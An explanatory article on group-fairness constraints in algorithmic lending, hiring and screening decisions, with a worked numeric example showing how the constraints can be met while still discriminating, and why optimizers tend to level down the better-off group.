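# How Group-Fairness Constraints Can Be Met While Defeating Their Purpose

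## What does a group-fairness constraint require, and what is it for?

Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use software to predict who will repay a loan, do a job well, fall ill or commit another offense, and the resulting decisions often differ between men and women or between racial groups. A group-fairness constraint requires some statistic of those decisions, such as the share of applicants accepted, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. It is usually meant to protect people whose group has fared badly, but a system can meet it without helping any of them. The system can make the other group worse off, accept unqualified people just to meet the requirement, or choose weaker candidates over good ones.

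### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here "accept" and "reject". It usually gives each person a score, which estimates the probability that the person is qualified, and accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the best threshold is 1/2 if accepting an unqualified person is as bad as rejecting a qualified one. Accepting someone with a 0.6 chance of being qualified is right six times in ten, while rejecting them is right only four times in ten. If one mistake is worse than the other, the threshold moves. In the diabetes example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), patients benefit from screening once their estimated risk passes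 1.5%, because a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary test.

All this assumes that the scores are calibrated within each group. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. Scores can be calibrated for a population as a whole but not for a group within it. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk without using race or ethnicity, Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had diabetes at a rate close to 2%.

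Take an invented case with 600 applicants, 300 in each of two groups, and scores that are calibrated in both.

| Probability of being qualified | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 180 |

The most accurate rule accepts everyone above 0.5, which is 180 members of A (60%) and 60 members of B (20%). In A, the expected number of correct decisions is 108 among the people at 0.9, 36 among those at 0.6 and 96 among the rejected people at 0.2, or 240 in all. The same sum for B is 54 + 36 + 144 = 234. The expected total is 474 correct decisions out of 600, or 79%. No rule based on these scores can do better, because this one already gives every applicant the decision more likely to be right.

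Four statistics describe how the rule treats each group.

| Statistic | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that is in fact qualified | 168 of 300 (56%) | 114 of 300 (38%) |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of qualified people whom the rule accepts | 144 of 168 (86%) | 54 of 114 (47%) |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified people whom the rule accepts | 36 of 132 (27%) | 6 of 186 (3%) |
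| Precision | Share of accepted people who are qualified | 144 of 180 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, 144 successes in A and 54 in B, and differ only in their denominators. Unlike them, the base rate depends only on the applicants, so no choice of threshold can change it.

### Four constraints and the harms behind them

Most of the literature works with four constraints. A recent paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, *FairBED* (2026), defines the same four. In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the rule accepts a person, $Y=1$ means that the person is qualified, and $G$ is the person's group. The vertical bar means "given that".

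Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The formula for demographic parity does not include qualification. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) pairs each constraint with the direct harm it addresses, which for demographic parity is not being selected for jobs, loans or education. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) criticizes demographic parity but grants that it seems desirable because it equalizes outcomes between protected groups and everyone else.

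There is also a better reason for leaving qualification out: the records of who was "qualified" may be untrustworthy. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of arrests as a measure of crime. Police forces send more officers to minority neighborhoods and so make more arrests there, which distorts any error rate computed from those arrests. An acceptance rate avoids this distortion because it doesn't depend on records of who was qualified.

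Demographic parity has a rough counterpart in American employment law, the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the example above, the ratio is one third. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a fairness-measurement toolkit, developers often misapply the rule as a general test of fairness, when a violation is only preliminary evidence of discrimination in one area of federal law. The US government has recently been retreating from the broader idea that a practice can discriminate through its effects, without intent. The Education Department dropped its rule based on that idea in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a similar proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

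Equal opportunity requires equal recall:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with borrowers in mind. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The harm it addresses is turning away a qualified applicant or, in medicine, missing a cancer at screening. In the example, a qualified member of B has a 47% chance of acceptance and a qualified member of A has 86%. Hardt and colleagues considered it an advantage that a perfect predictor always satisfies their constraint. Demographic parity would forbid a perfect predictor here, because such a predictor would accept 56% of A and 38% of B.

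Equal opportunity places no limit on mistaken acceptances. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring case in which the rule accepts one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, which satisfies the constraint exactly, and also accepts 94 unqualified men. Equalized odds closes this gap by requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal recall:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

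Hardt and colleagues, who proposed this constraint too, wanted to penalize models that work well only for the majority and to shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can collect better data. The constraint suits decisions in which false positives and false negatives both do harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of risky surgery, since performing it can harm a patient who doesn't need it and withholding it can harm one who does.

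Predictive parity requires equal precision:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Requiring equal precision is meant to ensure that a positive prediction means the same thing for every group (*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, 2026). This matters most when a positive decision is a burden, as when police software flags someone as a person of interest. Mittelstadt and colleagues use prisons to explain how equal precision differs from equal false positive rates. Precision depends on the share of people in jail who are innocent, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are in jail.

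Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) makes this point in general terms, and the example illustrates it. Scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same, but precision is 80% in A and 90% in B because A has 60 people with a score of 0.6 who clear the threshold and B has none. The better-off group, meaning the group that does better on the constrained statistic before the constraint is applied, can therefore change with the statistic. In the example, it is A for acceptance and recall but B for precision.

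Nor can a designer simply demand everything at once. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, and an identity shows why they can hold together. Writing $p$ for a group's base rate:

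$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

For group A this gives (0.56/0.44) × (0.20/0.80) × 0.857, which is the 27% in the table. If two groups have equal but imperfect precision and different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so they cannot also have equal recall and equal false positive rates (unless the rule identifies no qualified person). In the Florida data that Chouldechova studied, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Someone has to choose which statistic to equalize, and that choice depends on which harm matters most in the case at hand.

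### How developers impose a constraint

A developer can intervene in the data, in the training, or in the finished decisions. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that changed the data, 212 that changed the training and 56 that adjusted a trained model or its output, with some doing more than one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still describes this three-way division as the usual one.

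Some methods change the data before the model is trained. "Massaging" switches the recorded labels of people near the border between acceptance and rejection, where switching reduces accuracy least. Reweighing gives more weight in training to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they should be, such as successful members of the disadvantaged group.

Training normally minimizes a loss function, a number that grows with the model's errors. Developers can add to the loss a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, or they can require training to keep the gap within a set limit.

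Adjusting the finished decisions leaves the model unchanged. The developer sets a separate threshold on the model's scores for each group, choosing the thresholds that satisfy the constraint with the least loss of utility (benefits minus costs). The method of Hardt and colleagues is of this type and needs only each person's score and group at the moment of decision. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that under fairly mild conditions, the rule with the highest utility among all those that satisfy demographic parity applies one threshold per group. Without a constraint, the best rule applies a single threshold to everybody.

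Penalties, limits and threshold searches all rely on an optimizer, a procedure that searches for the solution that scores best on a stated objective. The objective is usually accuracy, and the constraint restricts the search. Factors that aren't included in either the objective or the constraint don't influence the result.

### What the constraints leave open

Every formula above sets one group's rate equal to another's, but none sets a level that the rate should reach. The usual measurements don't include a target level either. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows standard practice in reporting the absolute difference between groups, with zero as perfect parity. That difference is zero whether both groups have an acceptance rate of 60% or both have a rate of 20%.

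A rule that accepts all 600 applicants satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, because acceptance, recall and the false positive rate are all 100% in both groups. It is right for 282 people, or 47%. A rule that accepts no one satisfies the same three constraints with every rate at zero, and it is right 53% of the time. A lottery that gives each applicant a 30% chance satisfies them too. When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, they acknowledged that any rule that ignores all information about the applicants meets it trivially.

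Predictive parity is slightly harder to satisfy trivially. Accepting everyone makes each group's precision equal to its base rate, 56% in one and 38% in the other, and accepting no one leaves precision undefined. But predictive parity also doesn't specify how high the shared precision must be. A rule that accepts only people with a 0.9 probability of being qualified has 90% precision in both groups, and a rule that accepts only people with a 0.2 probability has 20% precision in both. The second rule meets the constraint exactly while rejecting every strong applicant. This is an extreme form of cherry-picking, which means accepting a person while rejecting someone from the same group who is more likely to be qualified.

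Nobody would deploy these rules on purpose. The accuracy objective excludes the silliest ones, though the standard defense is that it excludes them all. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that many rules satisfy any given criterion and that a policymaker must still choose among them, and they assume that the policymaker chooses the one with the highest utility. The objective then determines the selection rate at which the groups are made equal. If a developer wants demographic parity in the example, raising B to A's rate of 60% means accepting 120 more members of B. Lowering A to B's rate of 20% means rejecting 120 previously accepted members of A without accepting anyone else from B. This is called leveling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off when this is not needed to help anyone else. Both routes reduce the measured gap from 40 percentage points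 to zero, but demographic parity was supposed to address lack of selection, and the second route still leaves 240 members of B without a place.

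## How can equal acceptance rates hide discrimination?

A decision maker can accept the same share of each group, as demographic parity requires, and still pick the wrong people from one of them. This is subtler than achieving parity by lowering one group's acceptance rate. Dwork and colleagues described the problem in 2011, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a credit card company was using a tracking network to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups by location, browsing history and shopping habits. The concern was that this could lead to steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse credit offers. Their paper gives three examples in which demographic parity, a seemingly natural safeguard, holds but the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" to individuals.

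### Choosing the wrong people

The example called "reduced utility" shows that equal acceptance rates can hide discrimination even when nobody intends harm. Suppose that the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the other group does the reverse. An organization that wants talented people and recruits economists at equal rates from both groups will get the most talented students from one group and the less talented from the other, because it doesn't know how the two cultures differ. Hiding group membership from the organization would not help, because the mistake comes from ignoring group membership.

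In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a decision maker accepts unqualified members of a group, and their failures are later used to justify excluding the whole group. Suppose that the lender in the running example accepts 120 people, or 40%, from each group. In A, it accepts the 120 people who each have a 0.9 probability of being qualified, of whom 108 should succeed. In B, the number who succeed depends on whom it accepts.

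| How the lender chooses 120 members of B | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The best available: 60 people at 0.9 and 60 at 0.4 | 78 | 65% |
| At random | about 46 | 38% |
| All from the lowest band, at 0.2 | 24 | 20% |

Demographic parity holds exactly in all three cases. With the worst selection, anyone who later compares the records will see a 90% success rate in A and 20% in B, and may conclude that lending to B is a waste of money. The records don't include the 60 members of B who were as likely to succeed as anyone accepted from A. Even the best selection leaves a gap of 25 percentage points, because B has only 60 people at 0.9 and the lender fills the other places from the 0.4 band. Comparing success rates can therefore mislead people even when the lender chose as well as it could.

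Equal acceptance rates can hide careless random selection as well as malicious selection of the worst minority applicants. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a college that vets its majority applicants carefully but picks the right number of minority applicants at random. Dwork and colleagues had heard of something similar in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether they are the strongest ones.

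Demographic parity does not force a lender to choose badly. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that maximizing utility under the constraint partly fixes the problem because it requires careful selection in every group. An optimizer that counts successes would pick the selection with 78. But this solution assumes that the lender wants the people it accepts to succeed, which a malicious lender does not, and that it can tell who will. The organization recruiting economists already believes that it is choosing the most talented people, so telling it to maximize utility would not change whom it chooses.

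*Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) uses the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a different problem, which affects equal opportunity. Suppose that some defendants will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend and the judge imprisons them, they do reoffend and are recorded as unqualified. This removes them from the calculation of recall, so the algorithm can meet the constraint by changing who counts as qualified. Blandin and Kash propose counting a person as qualified if some available decision would have turned out well for both the decision-maker and that person.

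The third of the original examples, "subset targeting", works because parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its parts. An advertiser can show a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of the other group who are very unlikely to. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but a click strongly suggests that the person belongs to the first group.

The same trick can exclude people. Dwork and colleagues imagine a constraint that protects HIV-positive people and a business that wants no customers with AIDS. The business puts everyone with AIDS and an equal share of HIV-negative people in one category, then refuses to deal with anyone in it. Parity between HIV-positive people and everyone else still holds. Subset targeting can also happen without ill will. If an advertiser profits mainly from reaching people with AIDS, an optimizer can satisfy parity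 while showing the advertisement to them and not to other HIV-positive people.

### A catalogue of discriminatory practices

An appendix to the paper lists six practices that a good definition of fairness should prevent. The practices require different degrees of bad intent, and demographic parity prevents only some of them.

| Practice | What happens | What it takes | Does demographic parity exclude it? |
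|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant explicit discrimination | The decision maker checks people's group and gives one group a worse outcome | Intent | Yes, if the worse outcome is a lower acceptance rate |
| Redundant encoding | Other data reveal people's group and replace the explicit check | Ignorance is enough | Yes for the whole group, but not for parts of it |
| Redlining | A lender denies or limits services in certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color | Intent | Only if the lender doesn't make up the numbers elsewhere |
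| Cutting off a segment | A business drops a set of customers in which the group is overrepresented | Ignorance is enough | Only if the business doesn't make up the numbers elsewhere |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | The decision maker accepts the wrong members of the group | Carelessness is enough | No |
| Reverse tokenism | A bank rejects an excellent applicant from the other group to rebut a charge of discrimination | Intent | No |

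Deleting race or sex from the data does not work when other variables reveal the same information, a problem called redundant encoding. The "Gaydar" study by Jernigan and Mistree used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. A program can use such a pattern without anyone knowing it exists. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of St. George's medical school in London, whose screening program was trained on past decisions in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. The program learned to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and the bias persisted after non-native speakers' English had improved.

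Demographic parity limits this kind of harm, since a program that rejects most of a group will fail the test no matter how it identifies the group's members. Redlining is harder to rule out, because a lender can refuse everyone in a poor minority neighborhood and accept enough members of the same minority in richer areas to equalize the two groups' acceptance rates.

In reverse tokenism, a bank rejects a token applicant from the majority group. If a rejected minority applicant complains of discrimination, the bank points to this person, who was obviously better qualified and didn't get a loan either. The bank needs only one such person, so the acceptance rates hardly change.

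The paper's introduction also mentions doing business with the "wrong" subset of a group, possibly to prove a point. The appendix treats this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The introduction mentions reverse redlining as well, which usually means selling loans on bad terms in neighborhoods that other lenders avoid. Equal acceptance rates don't rule this out, because the victims get their loans. A regulator would also have to compare the terms.

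### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed to protect individuals directly, by requiring that similar people receive similar decisions. This approach is now known as individual fairness. It assumes a measure of distance $d(x,y)$, which is small when two people $x$ and $y$ are similar for the task at hand. A classifier $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, and $D$ measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The requirement, called a Lipschitz condition, is

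$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y$$

When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, and $D$ is the ordinary statistical distance, two people's chances of acceptance may differ by at most the distance between the two people. In an example from Fleisher, two college applicants have nearly identical records and a distance of 0.01, but one comes from a richer family. If the richer applicant has a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, the difference of 0.2 exceeds 0.01, so this pair alone proves that the condition is violated. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that under any notion of individual fairness, every violation should be provable from finite evidence, as it is here.

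Many classifiers satisfy the condition, so the decision maker picks the one with the lowest expected loss. Finding that classifier is a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear, and computers can solve such problems efficiently. The running example is small enough to solve by hand if the distance between two people is the difference between their scores.

| Probability of being qualified | Chance of acceptance, most accurate rule | Chance of acceptance, most accurate rule under the Lipschitz condition |
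|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The condition excludes the malicious selection from B, which accepts members of A who score 0.9 and rejects members of B with the same score. It also excludes the ordinary threshold of 0.5, which accepts everyone at 0.6 and no one at 0.4, although their scores differ by only 0.2. The best permitted rule has to use a lottery, and its expected accuracy is 70%, compared with 79% for the threshold.

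The permitted rule doesn't equalize acceptance rates either, since it accepts 36% of A and 18% of B. Dwork and colleagues proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap the condition allows is the "Earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. Here it is 0.18, so the gap of 18 percentage points is the largest allowed.

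The Lipschitz condition leaves room for discrimination when groups are far apart. Suppose that a minority makes up a tenth of the population, that nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, and that they account for half of all low scorers. A hostile lender could show low scorers an insulting advertisement in place of its ordinary one. That would drive away nine tenths of the minority and only a tenth of everyone else, while treating people with similar scores alike, as the condition requires. The paper's introduction says that the condition prevents a business from cutting off a segment of customers in this way, but the paper's later analysis shows that it can fail to.

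The paper responds by requiring demographic parity, keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxing it between groups. The relaxation is hard to avoid. Xu and Strohmer proved, under mild assumptions, that the most accurate way to give two groups the same distribution of predictions violates a Lipschitz condition that applies across groups, unless the distributions already matched. This is because people with the same original prediction have to receive different final predictions depending on their group.

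Not everyone agrees that this is a real conflict between principles. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that both approaches express the same moral concerns and rarely conflict when applied to a particular case. Whether they conflict depends largely on what the distance is supposed to measure. If B's scores understate its members' potential because they had fewer opportunities, it makes sense to treat the strongest members of B as similar to the strongest members of A. With distances adjusted this way, the Lipschitz condition can itself lead to demographic parity.

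### Who decides which people are similar?

Individual fairness depends heavily on how distance is measured. If every distance in the running example were five times as large, people at 0.6 and 0.4 would be 1 apart, and the ordinary threshold would satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organization would supply the measure and keep it open to public debate. They cited credit scores and colleges' combinations of grades and test scores as measures already in use, but admitted that justifying the assumption that a suitable measure is available was one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

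Fleisher objects that nobody can build the measure without first deciding what is fair. One university gives black applicants extra points because they have had less access to test preparation. Another prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Each university can define a distance between applicants that makes its policy satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so deciding which policy is fair requires a separate moral judgment.

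Some researchers try to learn the distance from people's judgments about which cases are alike. Averaging many judgments removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still describes specifying a meaningful comparison as a recurring challenge. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most work concentrates on improving the distance and leaves unclear how close two people must be to count as similar.

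Even with a perfect measure, treating everyone identically would always satisfy the condition. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same arbitrary amount. As with demographic parity, the objective has to exclude such solutions.

The condition also doesn't require better candidates to do better. In the running example, a rule that gave people at 0.9 a 10% chance of acceptance and people at 0.2 an 80% chance would satisfy it, since the chances differ by exactly the distance of 0.7. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows how to do this selectively. The manipulator starts with a fair score from 0 to 100, reverses the order of everyone between 60 and 70, and lowers all scores above 70 by 20 points, so that someone at 62 now has 58 and someone at 69 has 51. No two people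 are further apart than before, so the new score satisfies the condition if the old one did. If most members of a group had scores between 60 and 70, its weaker members now rank above its stronger ones. This recreates the self-fulfilling prophecy that individual fairness was supposed to prevent. The manipulation works only when the group is concentrated in a suitable range and the manipulator accepts the side effects on other people.

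### Checking many subgroups at once

Another response is to keep group statistics but apply them to many more groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women but rejects all black women and all white men. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so checking race and sex separately reveals no disparity.

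Their solution is to test every subgroup that a chosen class of rules can pick out from protected attributes such as race and sex. For demographic parity, each subgroup $g$ must satisfy

$$\alpha(g) \times \beta(g) \le \gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $\beta$ is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the permitted violation. For black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The class of rules has to be limited, because otherwise one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it gets wrong.

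The number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do well on real data.

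They used this result to train fairer classifiers through a game between two programs. In each of thousands of rounds, an "auditor" searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a "learner" adjusts the classifier to reduce both its errors and that violation. They tested the method on data from 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor looked for unequal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial statistics. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with an error rate of about 12% and a violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 21% and no violation. Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time, so eliminating the violation removed about half of the classifier's advantage over that guess.

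A more encouraging follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), used four datasets and found large gains in fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. It also found that classifiers constrained only on whole groups were substantially unfair to subgroups, so the problem also occurs outside invented examples.

Subgroup auditing detects subset targeting when protected attributes define the subset and the subset is large enough. Multiplying by $\alpha$ weakens the protection for small groups. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and a classifier accepts 40% of people overall, it can reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population, because 0.02 × 0.4 is 0.008, which is less than $\gamma$. Some allowance is necessary because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's acceptance rate.

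The auditor also sees only protected attributes, and may not even know what other data the classifier uses. Interest in a product is not a protected attribute, so the auditor would miss the advertiser who targets interested members of one group and uninterested members of the other. Qualification isn't a protected attribute either. In the running example, both selections from B accept 40%, so an audit of acceptance rates by group can't distinguish the one with 78 expected successes from the one with 24. An audit of recall could, because recall in A is 64%, while in B it is 68% with the better selection and 21% with the worse one. But calculating recall requires knowing how many rejected applicants would have succeeded, and a lender never finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

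## Why does the cheapest route to equality make the better-off group worse off?

An optimizer that maximizes accuracy avoids the bad selections described above because it accepts the strongest candidates in each group. But it must still accept both groups at the same rate. Unless the developer specifies that rate, it will normally fall between the two original rates, so the better-off group loses places even when nobody else needs them.

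### What a changed decision costs

Accepting a person whose probability of being qualified is $p$ is correct with probability $p$, and rejecting the same person is correct with probability $1-p$. Replacing the better decision with the worse one therefore costs, in expected correct decisions,

$$|p-(1-p)| = |2p-1|$$

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses the same weights to express a classifier's error rate. The weight is zero for a person at 0.5 and largest for people at 0 or 1. In the running example, the weight on reversing a decision is 0.2 for someone at 0.6 or 0.4, 0.6 for someone at 0.2, and 0.8 for someone at 0.9.

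Reversing any one decision changes that group's acceptance rate by a third of a percentage point. To close the gap with the least loss of accuracy, the optimizer therefore starts with the least certain cases, and each group has 60 of these. It rejects the 60 members of A at 0.6 and accepts the 60 members of B at 0.4, which brings both acceptance rates to 40%.

The same logic applies when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The loss from reversing a decision then grows with the distance between the person's score and the best threshold, so the decisions nearest that threshold change first. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that these are often people about whom the data are uninformative. The model's predictions for them are uncertain, so changing their decisions has little effect on its accuracy.

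### Three routes to parity

The optimizer could also have moved only one of the groups.

| Route | Decisions that change | Cost | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at 40% | Reject 60 members of A at 0.6; accept 60 members of B at 0.4 | 12 + 12 | 450 (75%) |
| Raise B to 60% | Accept 60 members of B at 0.4 and 60 at 0.2 | 12 + 36 | 426 (71%) |
| Lower A to 20% | Reject 60 members of A at 0.6 and 60 at 0.9 | 12 + 48 | 414 (69%) |

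Every route changes 120 decisions. Moving only one group loses more accuracy because that group's uncertain cases soon run out, and the remaining changes have to come from people about whom the model is fairly sure. Moving both groups toward each other uses the uncertain cases in both.

The 60 rejections in A do not help B. Suppose the lender accepts the same 60 extra members of B but leaves A alone. B's acceptance rate is still 40%, A's stays at 60%, and the expected number of correct decisions is 462 (77%) instead of 450. This policy is better for A, no worse for B and more accurate. The optimizer's solution is therefore Pareto-dominated, which means that another solution is at least as good for every group and better for one. Only the constraint rules out the better policy, because the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points. According to *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*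 (2026), models trained with fairness constraints or penalties often have this defect, in that one group's performance could improve without harming the others.

### Why separate thresholds are optimal

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in two steps that the best rule under demographic parity applies one threshold per group. The first step takes the shared acceptance rate as fixed. The best way to fill the places within each group is then to accept the people with the highest scores, which amounts to setting a threshold. The second step chooses the rate. Each increase brings in people with lower scores than the last, so the added benefit keeps shrinking, and there is a single best rate.

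Their argument also explains why the better-off group loses. If both groups are accepted at A's original rate, the last person accepted from A is a toss-up and the last from B is worse than that, so lowering the shared rate improves accuracy. If both are accepted at B's original rate, the next person in line in B is a toss-up and the next in A is better than that, so raising the rate improves accuracy. The best shared rate must therefore lie between the two original rates, which means A's rate falls. In the running example, the best shared rate is 40%. Going higher would add people at 0.6 from A and 0.2 from B, whose average of 0.4 is below 0.5, so accuracy would fall. Going lower would also reduce accuracy, because it would remove people at 0.9 and 0.4, who average 0.65.

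The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The decision maker knows each person's true probability of being qualified. Real systems only estimate it.
- These probabilities cover the whole range from 0 to 1 without clumps, so that some threshold produces any desired rate. The running example has four clumps, but thresholds of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B happen to give exactly 40%.
- The decision maker can infer each person's group from the available data.
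- Every positive decision costs the same, and every success brings the same benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that relaxing this would not significantly affect the result.
- Only immediate costs and benefits count. If accepting more members of B today would make the next generation of applicants stronger, the calculation leaves that out.

The result also covers equal false positive rates, and it survives if the constraint allows a small gap. Zeng and colleagues worked out where the thresholds go. If groups A and B make up shares $s_A$ and $s_B$ of the population, the most accurate rule under demographic parity uses

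$$\text{threshold}_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2s_A}, \qquad \text{threshold}_B = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2s_B}$$

where $t$ is zero without a constraint and grows as the permitted gap shrinks. The thresholds move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's threshold moves further, because one changed decision has more effect on a small group's rate. If B were a sixth of the population, its threshold would move five times as far as A's. A large better-off group may therefore give up little, while a small one can lose a lot.

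Zeng and colleagues also proved that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the running example, the loss stays at 0.2 per person because the model is equally uncertain about all 120 people. If the scores were spread smoothly, the optimizer would have to change decisions that the model was increasingly confident about.

Changing the technique doesn't avoid the problem. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible decision rule and a wide range of fairness measures, and found that the rules that best trade off fairness against the decision maker's utility always use group-specific thresholds. The available trade-offs depend on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on whether the developer adjusts the data, the training or the finished decisions.

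### Who falls, and does anyone rise?

People use "leveling down" for very different outcomes. If both groups in the example end up with a 40% acceptance rate, B's rate rises and A's falls. If A's rate drops to 20% to match B's, only A's changes. If the lender accepts just 30 people from each group, all at 0.9, both rates fall to 10% and parity still holds.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, reserve the term for cases in which the worse-off group gains nothing. When one group gains and the other loses, they call the result "zero-sum". They report that this is the usual pattern with tabular data, whereas earlier studies of image recognition found that every group did worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues also apply the term to A's loss when B gains, as long as B's gain did not depend on that loss. Their broader usage fits the running example better, because "zero-sum"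 suggests that B's 60 new places came from A, when the lender could have accepted those 60 people anyway.

Raising a group's statistic doesn't always benefit the group, either. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, screening helps patients whose risk is above 1.5%, a group that includes 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to set the risk threshold at about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Asian patients with a risk of 2% would then miss a test they need, and the increase in white patients screened would include people with a risk of 1.2%, for whom the test is expected to do more harm than good.

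Lending carries a similar risk. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) notes that a failed loan can bankrupt the customer as well as the lender. Raising B to 60% in the running example means lending to 60 people who each have a 0.2 probability of repaying, and we would expect 48 of them to default. This is a good reason not to insist on closing the gap entirely by approving more people in B, but it doesn't justify rejecting anyone in A.

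### When places are limited

So far the lender could accept as many people as it liked. Now suppose it has money for exactly 240 loans. The most accurate rule already uses all of them, 180 in A and 60 in B. Accepting 40% of each group also uses 240, with 120 in each. The decisions and the loss of accuracy are the same as before, but now each rejection in A frees a loan for someone in B. The policy that raised B to 40% and left A alone is no longer possible, because it would need 300 loans.

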